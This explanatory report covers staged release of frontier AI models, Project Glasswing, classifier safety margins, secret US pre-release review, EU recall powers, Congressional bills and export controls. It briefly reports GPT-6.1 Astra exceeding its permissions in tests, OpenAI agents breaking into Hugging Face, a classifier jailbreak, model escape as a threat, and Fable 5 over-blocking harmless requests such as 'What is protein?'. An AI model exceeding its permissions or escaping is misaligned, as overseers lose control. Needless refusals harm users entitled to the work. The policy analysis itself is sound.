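
A developer can withdraw a model only if it has kept control of the weights. It must also be willing to do so, which becomes harder as more customers build their work around the model. Adding users helps with learning and defence but makes withdrawal more disruptive.

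### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's language model GPT-2 wrote unusually coherent text for its time, and the company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI therefore released the model's four versions in order of size. It published the weights of the smallest, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019, followed by the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. OpenAI couldn't withdraw a model once it had published the weights, but after each release it could still decide whether to publish the next size up.

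OpenAI used the time to have outsiders study the larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), led by Irene Solaiman, reports the results. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's text. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, the next largest 6.72, and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. OpenAI said the small gap between the two largest versions made it more inclined to release the full model. It had also built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the largest version's output, but didn't consider it accurate enough to rely on alone. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI reported no strong evidence of actual misuse.

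Many AI researchers thought OpenAI's caution was excessive. Anima Anandkumar, then at Nvidia and the California Institute of Technology, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making it harder for other scientists to reproduce its work. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI therefore withheld very little by holding back its own version for another two months.

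The absence of misuse doesn't show who was right, because GPT-2 may never have been dangerous, or the people who might have misused it may have had no use for it yet. The credibility scores were probably the most useful result of the delay. They measured what the last release would add to the one before, which is close to what researchers now call marginal risk.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

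Anthropic staged the release of Mythos Preview differently, by giving selected organisations access to the model without releasing its weights. Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April 2026, let these organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

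The partners soon had more flaws than they could easily handle. By 22 May, they had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

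Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Fewer flaws have reached each successive step from discovery to repair.

| Step, as of 22 May 2026 | High or critical flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people, mostly outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
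| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

These groups are not strictly successive, since Anthropic sent some reports unchecked at the maintainers' request. But only 14 per cent of the serious flaws that maintainers knew about had a patch. Anthropic explained that many reports were still within the 90 days that finders usually allow before going public, and that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. It also said that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down.

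In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It said that general release would require safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had them yet.

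A week later it released one. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the safeguards over the preceding month, so the change may only mean that they had finished the work. Still, neither its May post nor its June post included a pass mark that an outsider could have checked. Such a condition depends heavily on the judgement of the developer, which has a commercial interest in the outcome.

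### One model as Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company released the same underlying model under two names on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners with fewer safeguards. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system tells the user and passes the request to a weaker model, Opus 4.8.

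Anthropic sorts requests about cybersecurity into four categories.

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power plant, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses include writing exploits and breaking into systems. Security professionals do these things with permission, and criminals do them without it.
- Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other available models can already find.
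- Benign uses include debugging, installing patches and analysing logs.

Anthropic intends to block the two most dangerous categories of requests in Fable 5. It also blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests and, by accident, some benign ones. It calls these extra blocked requests the "safety margin", and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A margin is useful because a classifier can't perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones. It effectively scores each request on how dangerous it looks and blocks those above a chosen threshold. If Anthropic lowers the threshold, the classifier misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones. The margin also helps against jailbreaks, since a user who tricks the classifier slightly may reach only the harmless requests inside the margin.

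Some made-up numbers show the price. Suppose a million requests arrive and 1,000 of them are harmful.

| | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin (misses 5% of harmful requests, blocks 1% of harmless ones) | 50 | 9,990 |
| Wide margin (misses 1%, blocks 5%) | 10 | 49,950 |

The wide margin catches 40 more harmful requests but blocks almost 40,000 more harmless ones, or about 1,000 for each extra harmful request caught. It is worth using only if the average harmful request does more than 1,000 times as much damage as a needless block. That may well be true when the harmful request is for a working exploit and the needless block sends a student's question to a slightly weaker model.

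If the users are instead vetted defenders, and only 10 requests in a million are harmful, the wide margin would still block about 40,000 more harmless requests but would catch, on average, less than half of one more harmful request. The ratio rises to about 100,000 harmless requests blocked for each harmful one caught. Each block also does more damage, because it interrupts real security work. This is the reason to release one model in two versions, with fewer safeguards for vetted users. The approach depends on the vetting, and a thief who takes over a partner's account gets the version with fewer safeguards.

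The margin was very wide at first. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes how the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to the weaker model. Anthropic soon corrected that response and later narrowed the biology margin so that it blocks many fewer harmless requests. In cybersecurity, the margin widened. After the US government suspended access to both models in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique Amazon had reported. It does so more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also flags ordinary coding work more often.

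An adjustable margin suits staged release because Anthropic can tighten or loosen it for every user at once as the company learns more. But affected users notice every false alarm, while a successful misuse may go undetected for months, so a developer that listens mainly to complaints will tend to loosen the margin.

### GPT-6 Astra and the release that failed its check

In September OpenAI also gave wider access to a model's general abilities than to its most dangerous ones. GPT-6 Astra was the first model it rated Critical for cyberattacks. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes a rollout that began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations and was to reach paying ChatGPT users and software developers "over the coming days". The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small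 group of testers. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

Anthropic waited nine weeks after giving partners Mythos Preview before releasing Fable 5 to the public. A first stage of a few days can reveal common faults, but it's too short for partners to repair much software. The lasting limit on Astra's functions matters more for security than the brief limit on who can use it.

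OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October, but in internal tests the model sometimes went beyond what it had permission to do. Reuters, relaying *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the release.

This is what a check between stages is supposed to do. Stopping then also caused relatively little disruption, because no customer had yet built anything on GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas the suspension of Fable 5 interrupted everyone who was using it. But the decision, like OpenAI's earlier pauses, followed the Hugging Face breach, so it is weak evidence of how the company would treat a failed test when there had been no recent breach.

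Vetting users more carefully would not have solved the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra. Vetting protects against people with bad intentions, but this model could have gone further than it should on an ordinary task from a well-meaning customer. Releasing it only to trusted partners at first would have limited how many systems it could access, but the partners themselves would still have been exposed.

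### Mistral Large 4 and the last stage

The French company Mistral offered its largest model, Mistral Large 4, through its own servers before publishing the weights. On 6 October 2026 it listed the model as a public preview, with open weights "coming soon". It had promised the weights by the end of the month and published them on Hugging Face on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

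Mistral therefore had 23 days to correct or withdraw the model for everyone. In Mistral's own tests, the model refused 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests, but users can now remove those refusals. Mistral acknowledges that the model could make real attacks easier and says it adjusted its safeguards accordingly.

A hosted preview is a sensible step before publication because it gives the developer a last chance to find serious problems while it can still act on them. Mistral weakened this advantage by promising a publication date. A company can break such a promise, but Mistral would have had a reason to only if the preview revealed something alarming within three weeks, which is not long for users to discover what a model can do.

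The risk from this release was probably modest. Chinese open-weight models already scored higher on the general index that Mistral cites, so if the model's cyber ability is in line with its general ability, publishing it gave attackers little they couldn't find elsewhere. The same sequence would be much more dangerous for a model that was ahead of every open one. Mistral also seems to see some value in restricting access, since it gives a specialised version of the model only to selected partners such as the security firm Orange Cyberdefense.

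### Whether patches arrive in time

According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Glasswing gave defenders "a window of time" to fix flaws. The security specialist Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

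Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws. For many of them, it published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that it can later use to prove that a document existed at the time and hasn't changed. The hash can show that Anthropic had a finding in April, but not that the finding was serious. CAISI's results were split on whether Mythos or GPT-5.5 was the better model.

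The share of findings that had been fixed fell as the number of findings grew. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes in Anthropic's public record in early September (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). By 9 November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), there were 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, an increase of nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in two months.

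Glasswing's low ratio of fixes to findings, 217 out of 37,966 or about 0.6 per cent, makes the project look worse than it is. The ratio became the headline of Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). But most of the findings are not yet public, and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. The fixes equal about 3 per cent of the 7,349 public findings. The record also leaves out many fixes. In May it covered only Anthropic's own open-source scans, and Mozilla's 271 fixes to one version of Firefox exceed its entire total. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has some interest in the subject, though its figures come from Anthropic.

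Even so, 3 per cent is poor, and the 90-day window that Anthropic cited in May can't explain it for flaws that maintainers have known about since then. Some of the reports may not deserve a fix. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a tool that many programs use to transfer data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they didn't describe vulnerabilities. Volunteers have to spend time on every such report, and Anthropic sends some without checking them first.

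Organisations that own their code can repair it much faster. Anthropic reported that business customers used Opus 4.7, a model on general release, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This supports the idea that AI helps defenders, but also suggests that a good part of the benefit doesn't require a restricted model.

A patch then has to reach the machines that need it. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a Linux flaw, reported by an Anthropic researcher, that can let an attacker take over some servers remotely without logging in. In mid-October, Linux developers published a fix that changed four lines of code, but Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the most widely used versions of Linux, were still listed as vulnerable on 31 October. The researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers that accept the relevant type of connection, and saw strangers scanning the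 internet for what looked like this flaw.

There was no sign of mass attacks at that point. But anyone can read the patch for an open-source program and work out the flaw it fixes, and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, has already done this cheaply for Firefox. For machines that update slowly, a head start can therefore end on the day the patch appears.

Attackers also need only one flaw, and there may be more than defenders can remove. In October OpenAI used an unreleased model to search Linux for flaws and got 948 working exploits, at about $1,279 each. Each exploit could give an ordinary account full control of the machine. Hackaday reports that other contributors fixed more than 100 similar flaws during the ten days of the scan, and that about 300 more were under public discussion. If hundreds remain after these repairs, an attacker with a similar model will probably still find one.

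A defender of the project could answer that some flaws are much more useful to attackers than others, and OpenAI says it is starting with the most critical. Partners also use these models to check new code before they ship it, a benefit that patch counts don't measure. A head start also gives people time to isolate old equipment, require stronger logins, and take other steps that protect against flaws nobody has found. Anthropic recommends several such measures for this reason.

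These answers have some force, but they suggest a shortage of people who can check reports, write repairs and install them. Neither finding more flaws nor giving the same overworked volunteers an extra month helps with that. Anthropic has offered up to $100 million in credits through Glasswing, and since August another $35 million to help secure open-source projects, compared with $4 million in direct donations at the launch. Credits can pay for a model to draft a patch, but a maintainer who has to review it in their spare time might prefer money.

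### Defenders left outside

Limited access also gives the chosen organisations an advantage. A bank with Mythos can search its own systems for weaknesses, and a security company can use it to offer customers something rivals can't. The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026) reported in May that European institutions still largely lacked access and that Mistral was building an alternative. If exclusion encourages others to build their own hacking models, a restriction meant to slow the spread of this ability may speed it up. One critic of Fable 5's limits, quoted in Fortune (2026), objected more broadly that concentrating such capabilities in a few hands slows progress and is bad for humanity.

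An excluded bank still benefits when partners such as Microsoft or Apple fix flaws in software everyone uses, which is the usual answer to concerns about its exclusion. But those fixes don't help with programs the bank wrote for itself or shared software it has set up badly, and attackers can exploit those too.

Anthropic has also widened access, and individual researchers and volunteer maintainers can now apply for the lowest tier of its verification programme. But it reviews applications for the highest tier with the US government, so a foreign power company's access may depend on what that government thinks of it. Wider access also weakens the original protection. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and people will probably need the strongest tools, and they are unlikely to all keep their accounts secure.

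Another approach is to share a model's results without letting people question the model directly. Since August, business customers have been able to submit their code for Mythos 5 to scan and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build the model into their products in the same way. Customers can't use such a product to ask for an exploit. This looks like the best answer to the complaint about excluded defenders, because it extends the benefit to many more people without giving them full access to the model. Customers still need some vetting, because an attacker could upload the code of a popular open-source program and would find the list of flaws as useful as its maintainer would.

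## Government review before release

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the first outside users of their models largely on their own. Since June 2026, the US government has asked to see the most capable models before those users do. The request is formally voluntary, but the government has kept the rules secret, and critics doubt that developers can refuse in practice. European Union law instead includes a power to withdraw models, and several bills in Congress would create such a power in the United States.

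### What the order of 2 June provides

Section 3 of the White House order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a five-step review.

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a set of tests of what a model can do in a cyberattack, and fix the level above which a model counts as a covered frontier model.
2. The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA.
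3. A developer may ask the government whether a model meets the definition, even while still developing it.
4. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property are meant to protect the developer during this time.
5. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

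The benchmark measures only cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the review. A model's tendency to exceed its permissions, the fault that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, would not trigger a review either.

The 30 days end when partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. News reports often leave out this distinction. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* and a column in Semafor both describe the period as 30 days before release, while the law firm Ropes & Gray keeps to the order's wording. If a developer gave partners a model nine weeks before the public, the gap between Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Fable 5, the government would have it for up to 93 days before the public. With a partner stage of five days, it would have the model for up to 35. Much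 of the government's warning therefore depends on how long the developer makes the partner stage, and the order sets no minimum.

A leaked earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the LessWrong forum post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. Trump had called off the signing of an earlier version because he didn't want the government to slow innovation.

Section 3 ends with the clause that disclaims mandatory licensing, preclearance and permits, but this clause protects developers less than it seems to. It limits only what agencies can do under that section, and section 5 leaves their powers under other laws intact, so the Commerce Department could still use export law against Anthropic ten days later. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't sue under the order over a 40-day review or a request that felt like a command.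 However, Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the government could not have made the review compulsory without a statute, and that the courts would have blocked an attempt.

The order also addressed the shortage of repairs that held back Project Glasswing. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to prevent duplicate scanning, confirm flaws and prioritize patches. CISA was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. This work may matter more than the review itself, because 30 days' warning of a dangerous ability doesn't give officials enough time to repair much software.

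### GPT-5.6, Astra and the unpublished framework

The government limited a release before its framework existed. On 26 June, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The company said it had shown officials the model's capabilities and its launch plans, and that the government had asked for the limited start. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes this statement, along with a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" because the company had planned open access. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given a broad launch the "green light".

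Accounts differ on how the partners were chosen. OpenAI said only that it had told the government of their participation, but *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the intelligence firm Stratfor, says the government vetted them. The difference matters because a government that only receives a list can't keep a company off it. De Mooy puts the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 and notes that nobody has published the criteria for joining.

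This case also shows a gap in the order. OpenAI had planned to release directly to the public, so until the government's request led to a partner stage, there was no partner release from which to count back 30 days.

Officials finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. But sources told Politico that the review would cover only top-tier models from US developers. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that would know the details.

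The framework also does not cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). One lobbyist told Axios that it was never suited to Chinese models such as Kimi K3, whose developers have no reason to volunteer for review. That is true, but it doesn't explain why American developers should skip review before publishing weights, when mistakes in open releases are the hardest to correct.

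OpenAI submitted Astra for review before its September launch, and Altman called the process "productive". Outsiders can't judge whether he is right because, as CBS News noted, neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results or even disclose that a review took place. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK AI Security Institute because its work depends on access to American models.

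The government has since put more of its public effort into a separate voluntary accord, which six companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes one page of commitments to internal controls, a team to check those controls, and outside audits. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month, and to aim for a first board-level review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These commitments check how a company runs its models and don't replace a government test of a particular model before release.

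A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to make recommendations around the beginning of February. Its head, Jay Clayton, has said it is considering mandatory incident reports (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*).

### Whether a voluntary review is a licence

The June order does not make it illegal to release a model without review, as a compulsory licence would, so the critics' case rests on what might happen to a developer that declines. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the export order against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, and that OpenAI gave way on GPT-5.6 two weeks later. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion on the day OpenAI announced the limited preview.

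Altman's complaint is the best evidence for this view, because a company that wanted to go slowly would be unlikely to call the delay bad news. But it concerns only one release, which was delayed by less than two weeks. No developer is known to have refused a review under the finished framework and then released its model, so the government's response to a refusal is unknown. Companies can also come under pressure without being threatened. Ropes & Gray warned in its note on the order that a voluntary scheme can become an expected standard once most large companies join, leaving the rest to explain why they haven't.

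Some critics object less to review than to the absence of rules. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer, an advocate of permissionless innovation, who expects a system "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told Fortune that review belongs in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving early access to only one political party's national committee, or holding back a model while a competitor in which the president's family had invested released its own. There is no sign that either has happened, but it would be hard for outsiders to find out if the criteria were secret.

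The same think tank accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. It wants Congress to grant that power openly, with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Thierer also calls the present system licensing, but his position differs from the think tank's.

American constitutional law gives some support to demands that government review follow set rules. Courts have not settled whether model weights are speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include free-speech protections either way. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), when it struck down Maryland's procedure for approving films before screening. A censor had to decide within a short, fixed time, go to court promptly to keep a film off the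 screen, and carry the burden of proof there. If weights are speech, a compulsory review without deadlines or access to a judge would probably fail that test.

Another complaint is that secrecy favours large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 25 groups from left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Officials had previewed it to selected companies but not to most smaller and open-source developers. If the review covers only the top American models, most of those developers have nothing to submit yet. The complaint is stronger for a company approaching the threshold, which can't plan for a review it knows nothing about, and for a security firm whose competitor gets a powerful model weeks earlier.

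Semafor's columnist defends the secrecy most directly. He thinks the review is really meant to give the government early notice of what is coming, and that officials would want to keep private what they learn about cyberattack and defence anyway. He doubts anyone will be able to certify a model as safe, so he thinks the government has little of substance to hide, though he concedes that a wholly secret process inspires no confidence.

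Publishing the tests would also make them less useful, because developers could train on them. A detailed cyber benchmark could reveal which kinds of systems the NSA considers hard to break into. These are good reasons to keep the tests classified, but they don't apply to a deadline or a right of appeal.

### What the government could publish

For decades the US government has published the encryption key length or processor speed that brings a product under export control, while keeping its assessment methods classified. De Mooy proposes that it do the same for AI by publishing the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence, the time limit and the possible outcomes, while keeping the technical findings secret where necessary.

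| Part of the review | What publication could give away | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and answers | Developers could train on them, and attackers could study them | Keep secret |
| Exact score that makes a model "covered" | A developer that learns its own scores could aim just below it | Keep secret, or publish a rough range |
| Description of the dangerous capability | Very little, since OpenAI already publishes its own | Publish |
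| Time limits, possible outcomes and appeals | Nothing about the tests | Publish |
| Criteria for choosing partners | Very little | Publish |
| Names of partners | Thieves would know whose accounts to attack | Let partners decide |
| Findings about a released model | Flaws that nobody has fixed yet | Publish a summary after repairs |
| Yearly numbers of reviews, their length and results | Possibly which company failed, since there are so few | Publish, grouped if necessary |

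The exact score is the hardest of these to decide. A number means little to people who can't run the test, but the order allows officials to share assessments with developers. A developer with several versions of a model could then submit the one that scored just below the threshold. A written description is harder to exploit this way, and it would also let a company predict, before it finished training, whether to expect a review.

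De Mooy would add a default that lets a developer release its model when the time runs out unless the government invokes a named legal power and gives its reasons. The government would then bear the consequences of a slow review. The default could also allow the release of a dangerous model because an agency was short of staff, which is a real worry with a testing centre as small as CAISI. A single extension with written reasons, like the one in the American AI Security Act, would reduce that risk without allowing an indefinite delay.

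Public reporting may have decreased. De Mooy cites reports that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI has since published assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so any such instruction didn't cover all assessments. Those two assessments also show that testers can publish scores, methods and weaknesses without revealing the private test tasks.

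### Powers in Europe and the US states

The European Commission has had enforceable powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can request that a provider reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that fails to comply with such a request faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents and run its own tests on a model, with access to the source code if necessary.

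Providers get several of the protections that the US framework's critics want. The Commission has to give its reasons and tell the provider how to challenge the decision. It normally has to give the provider at least ten working days to reply, but can skip this step in an emergency. The provider can then go to the EU's courts.

The EU's AI Act doesn't require the European Commission's approval before a release. The closest it comes to a review is through the EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory has to assess it, write a report and conclude that the risks are acceptable by criteria it set itself. It must send the report to the Commission's AI Office by the day of release. If it sends an interim version by then, it can send the full report up to 15 working days later, so officials may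 not see the complete assessment until after the public has the model.

The Commission can make up for a late review of a hosted model by ordering its withdrawal. Its power to recall models, borrowed from laws about toys and machinery, doesn't work well once a developer has published the weights, as Mistral did in October. The Commission can order the developer to remove the files but can't recover the copies.

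The California and New York laws require disclosure and give no official the power to block a release. California's law requires covered developers to publish their safety frameworks and release reports. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Both states enforce their laws with fines.

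California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's RAISE Act contained a similar ban when the legislature passed it in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's disclosure law. A disclosure law can still influence a release, because a company that has to publish its tests has more reason to run them properly, but it does little to stop a company from publishing alarming results and releasing the model anyway.

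OpenAI has proposed that Congress write the New York and California laws and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law and override the states' own rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A federal law based only on the New York and California laws would set common disclosure rules for the country but still give nobody the power to stop a release.

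### Bills in Congress

The main federal proposals differ in who could stop a model and at what point.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | When there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in July, under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | After an incident | Introduced in July |
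| American AI Security Act | The NSA, through a compulsory review | Before first release, for up to 60 days | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | An emergency authority | When the danger is serious and immediate | Outline published in November |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | When severe harm is foreseeable in the near term | Private draft |
| Sanders and Casar's bills | Nobody case by case, because the law itself imposes a pause | Until a federal review process is working | Introduced |
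| National AI Charter Act | A federal authority that approves high-risk systems | Before release | Framework published in October |

The FRONTIER Act would combine disclosure, audits by licensed outside organisations and emergency orders, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The Secretary could suspend a model's development as well as its release. According to PolicyRisk, another tracker, the bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in one incident, and sets civil penalties of up to $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, has been rewriting it so that states could keep stricter laws, and may go ahead without her Republican co-author.

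This kind of emergency power is better suited to a model that is already causing harm than to one awaiting release, because the evidence before release is usually a set of ambiguous test results. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level, but that falls far short of showing an imminent risk of 50 deaths. A government with only this power would probably have had to allow such a model's release and monitor it.

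The AI Kill Switch Act would not have covered the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents, which used an unreleased model, broke into Hugging Face during a test. The bill also applies only if a company offering the system earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, that would exempt any new model on the day of its release, though a new version might be covered if it counts as the same system as an earlier one.

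Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if officials could foresee it soon causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model (Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026)). Anthropic has an obvious interest in this rule because it lost two models to an order that no judge approved beforehand. A court hearing is still a sensible protection if the judge can act within hours when a hosted model is causing harm.

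Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an outline on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the outline includes independent safety tests, government authority to block models that fail them, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. The wait would apply to internal use, which a review tied to release would not cover.

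Other proposals are less settled. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes legislation that would create emergency authority and civil penalties while leaving states free to do more. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also let the government block unsafe models but would override state laws.

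Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause work on systems above a compute threshold, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan comes closest to ordinary licensing, since companies would need permission to operate and approval for high-risk systems. The plan doesn't yet define "AI company" (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026).

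Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks this is probably possible for an AI bill. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, or at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. Wiblin considers that much harder, although he thinks incident reporting and kill switches might attract majorities that large. So far, the federal government has used only export law to take a frontier model away from the public against its developer's wishes.

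## How export controls apply to AI models

The US government can use export law to stop a company from sharing a product abroad, and it needs neither a new act of Congress nor proof that the product has done harm. The current statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies through the Export Administration Regulations. These rules were easy enough to apply to machine tools, but they are harder to apply to a model's weights, and harder still to a hosted model whose weights never leave the country.

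### The questions a lawyer asks

An export lawyer works through five questions in order. If the answer to either of the first two is no, the company doesn't need a licence.

1. **Is the item covered?** This comes first under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. The rules cover almost anything made in or sent from the United States, foreign goods with enough American content, and some foreign goods made directly with American technology. They leave out published information. The lawyer also checks the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN).
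2. **Is there an export?** Sending an item abroad is one. The rules also cover moving it between two foreign countries (a reexport) and changing its user or use within one foreign country (an in-country transfer). A deemed export, to a foreign person inside the United States, counts as an export to the country where that person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residence.
3. **Who will receive it, and what for?** BIS sorts countries into groups. Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, and BIS usually treats Macau the same way. The location of a company's ultimate parent often matters too, so the Singapore branch of a Beijing company can count as Chinese.
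4. **Does it need a licence?** This depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use. An exception may remove the requirement if the exporter meets certain conditions.
5. **Will BIS grant one?** BIS may start from a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or neither.

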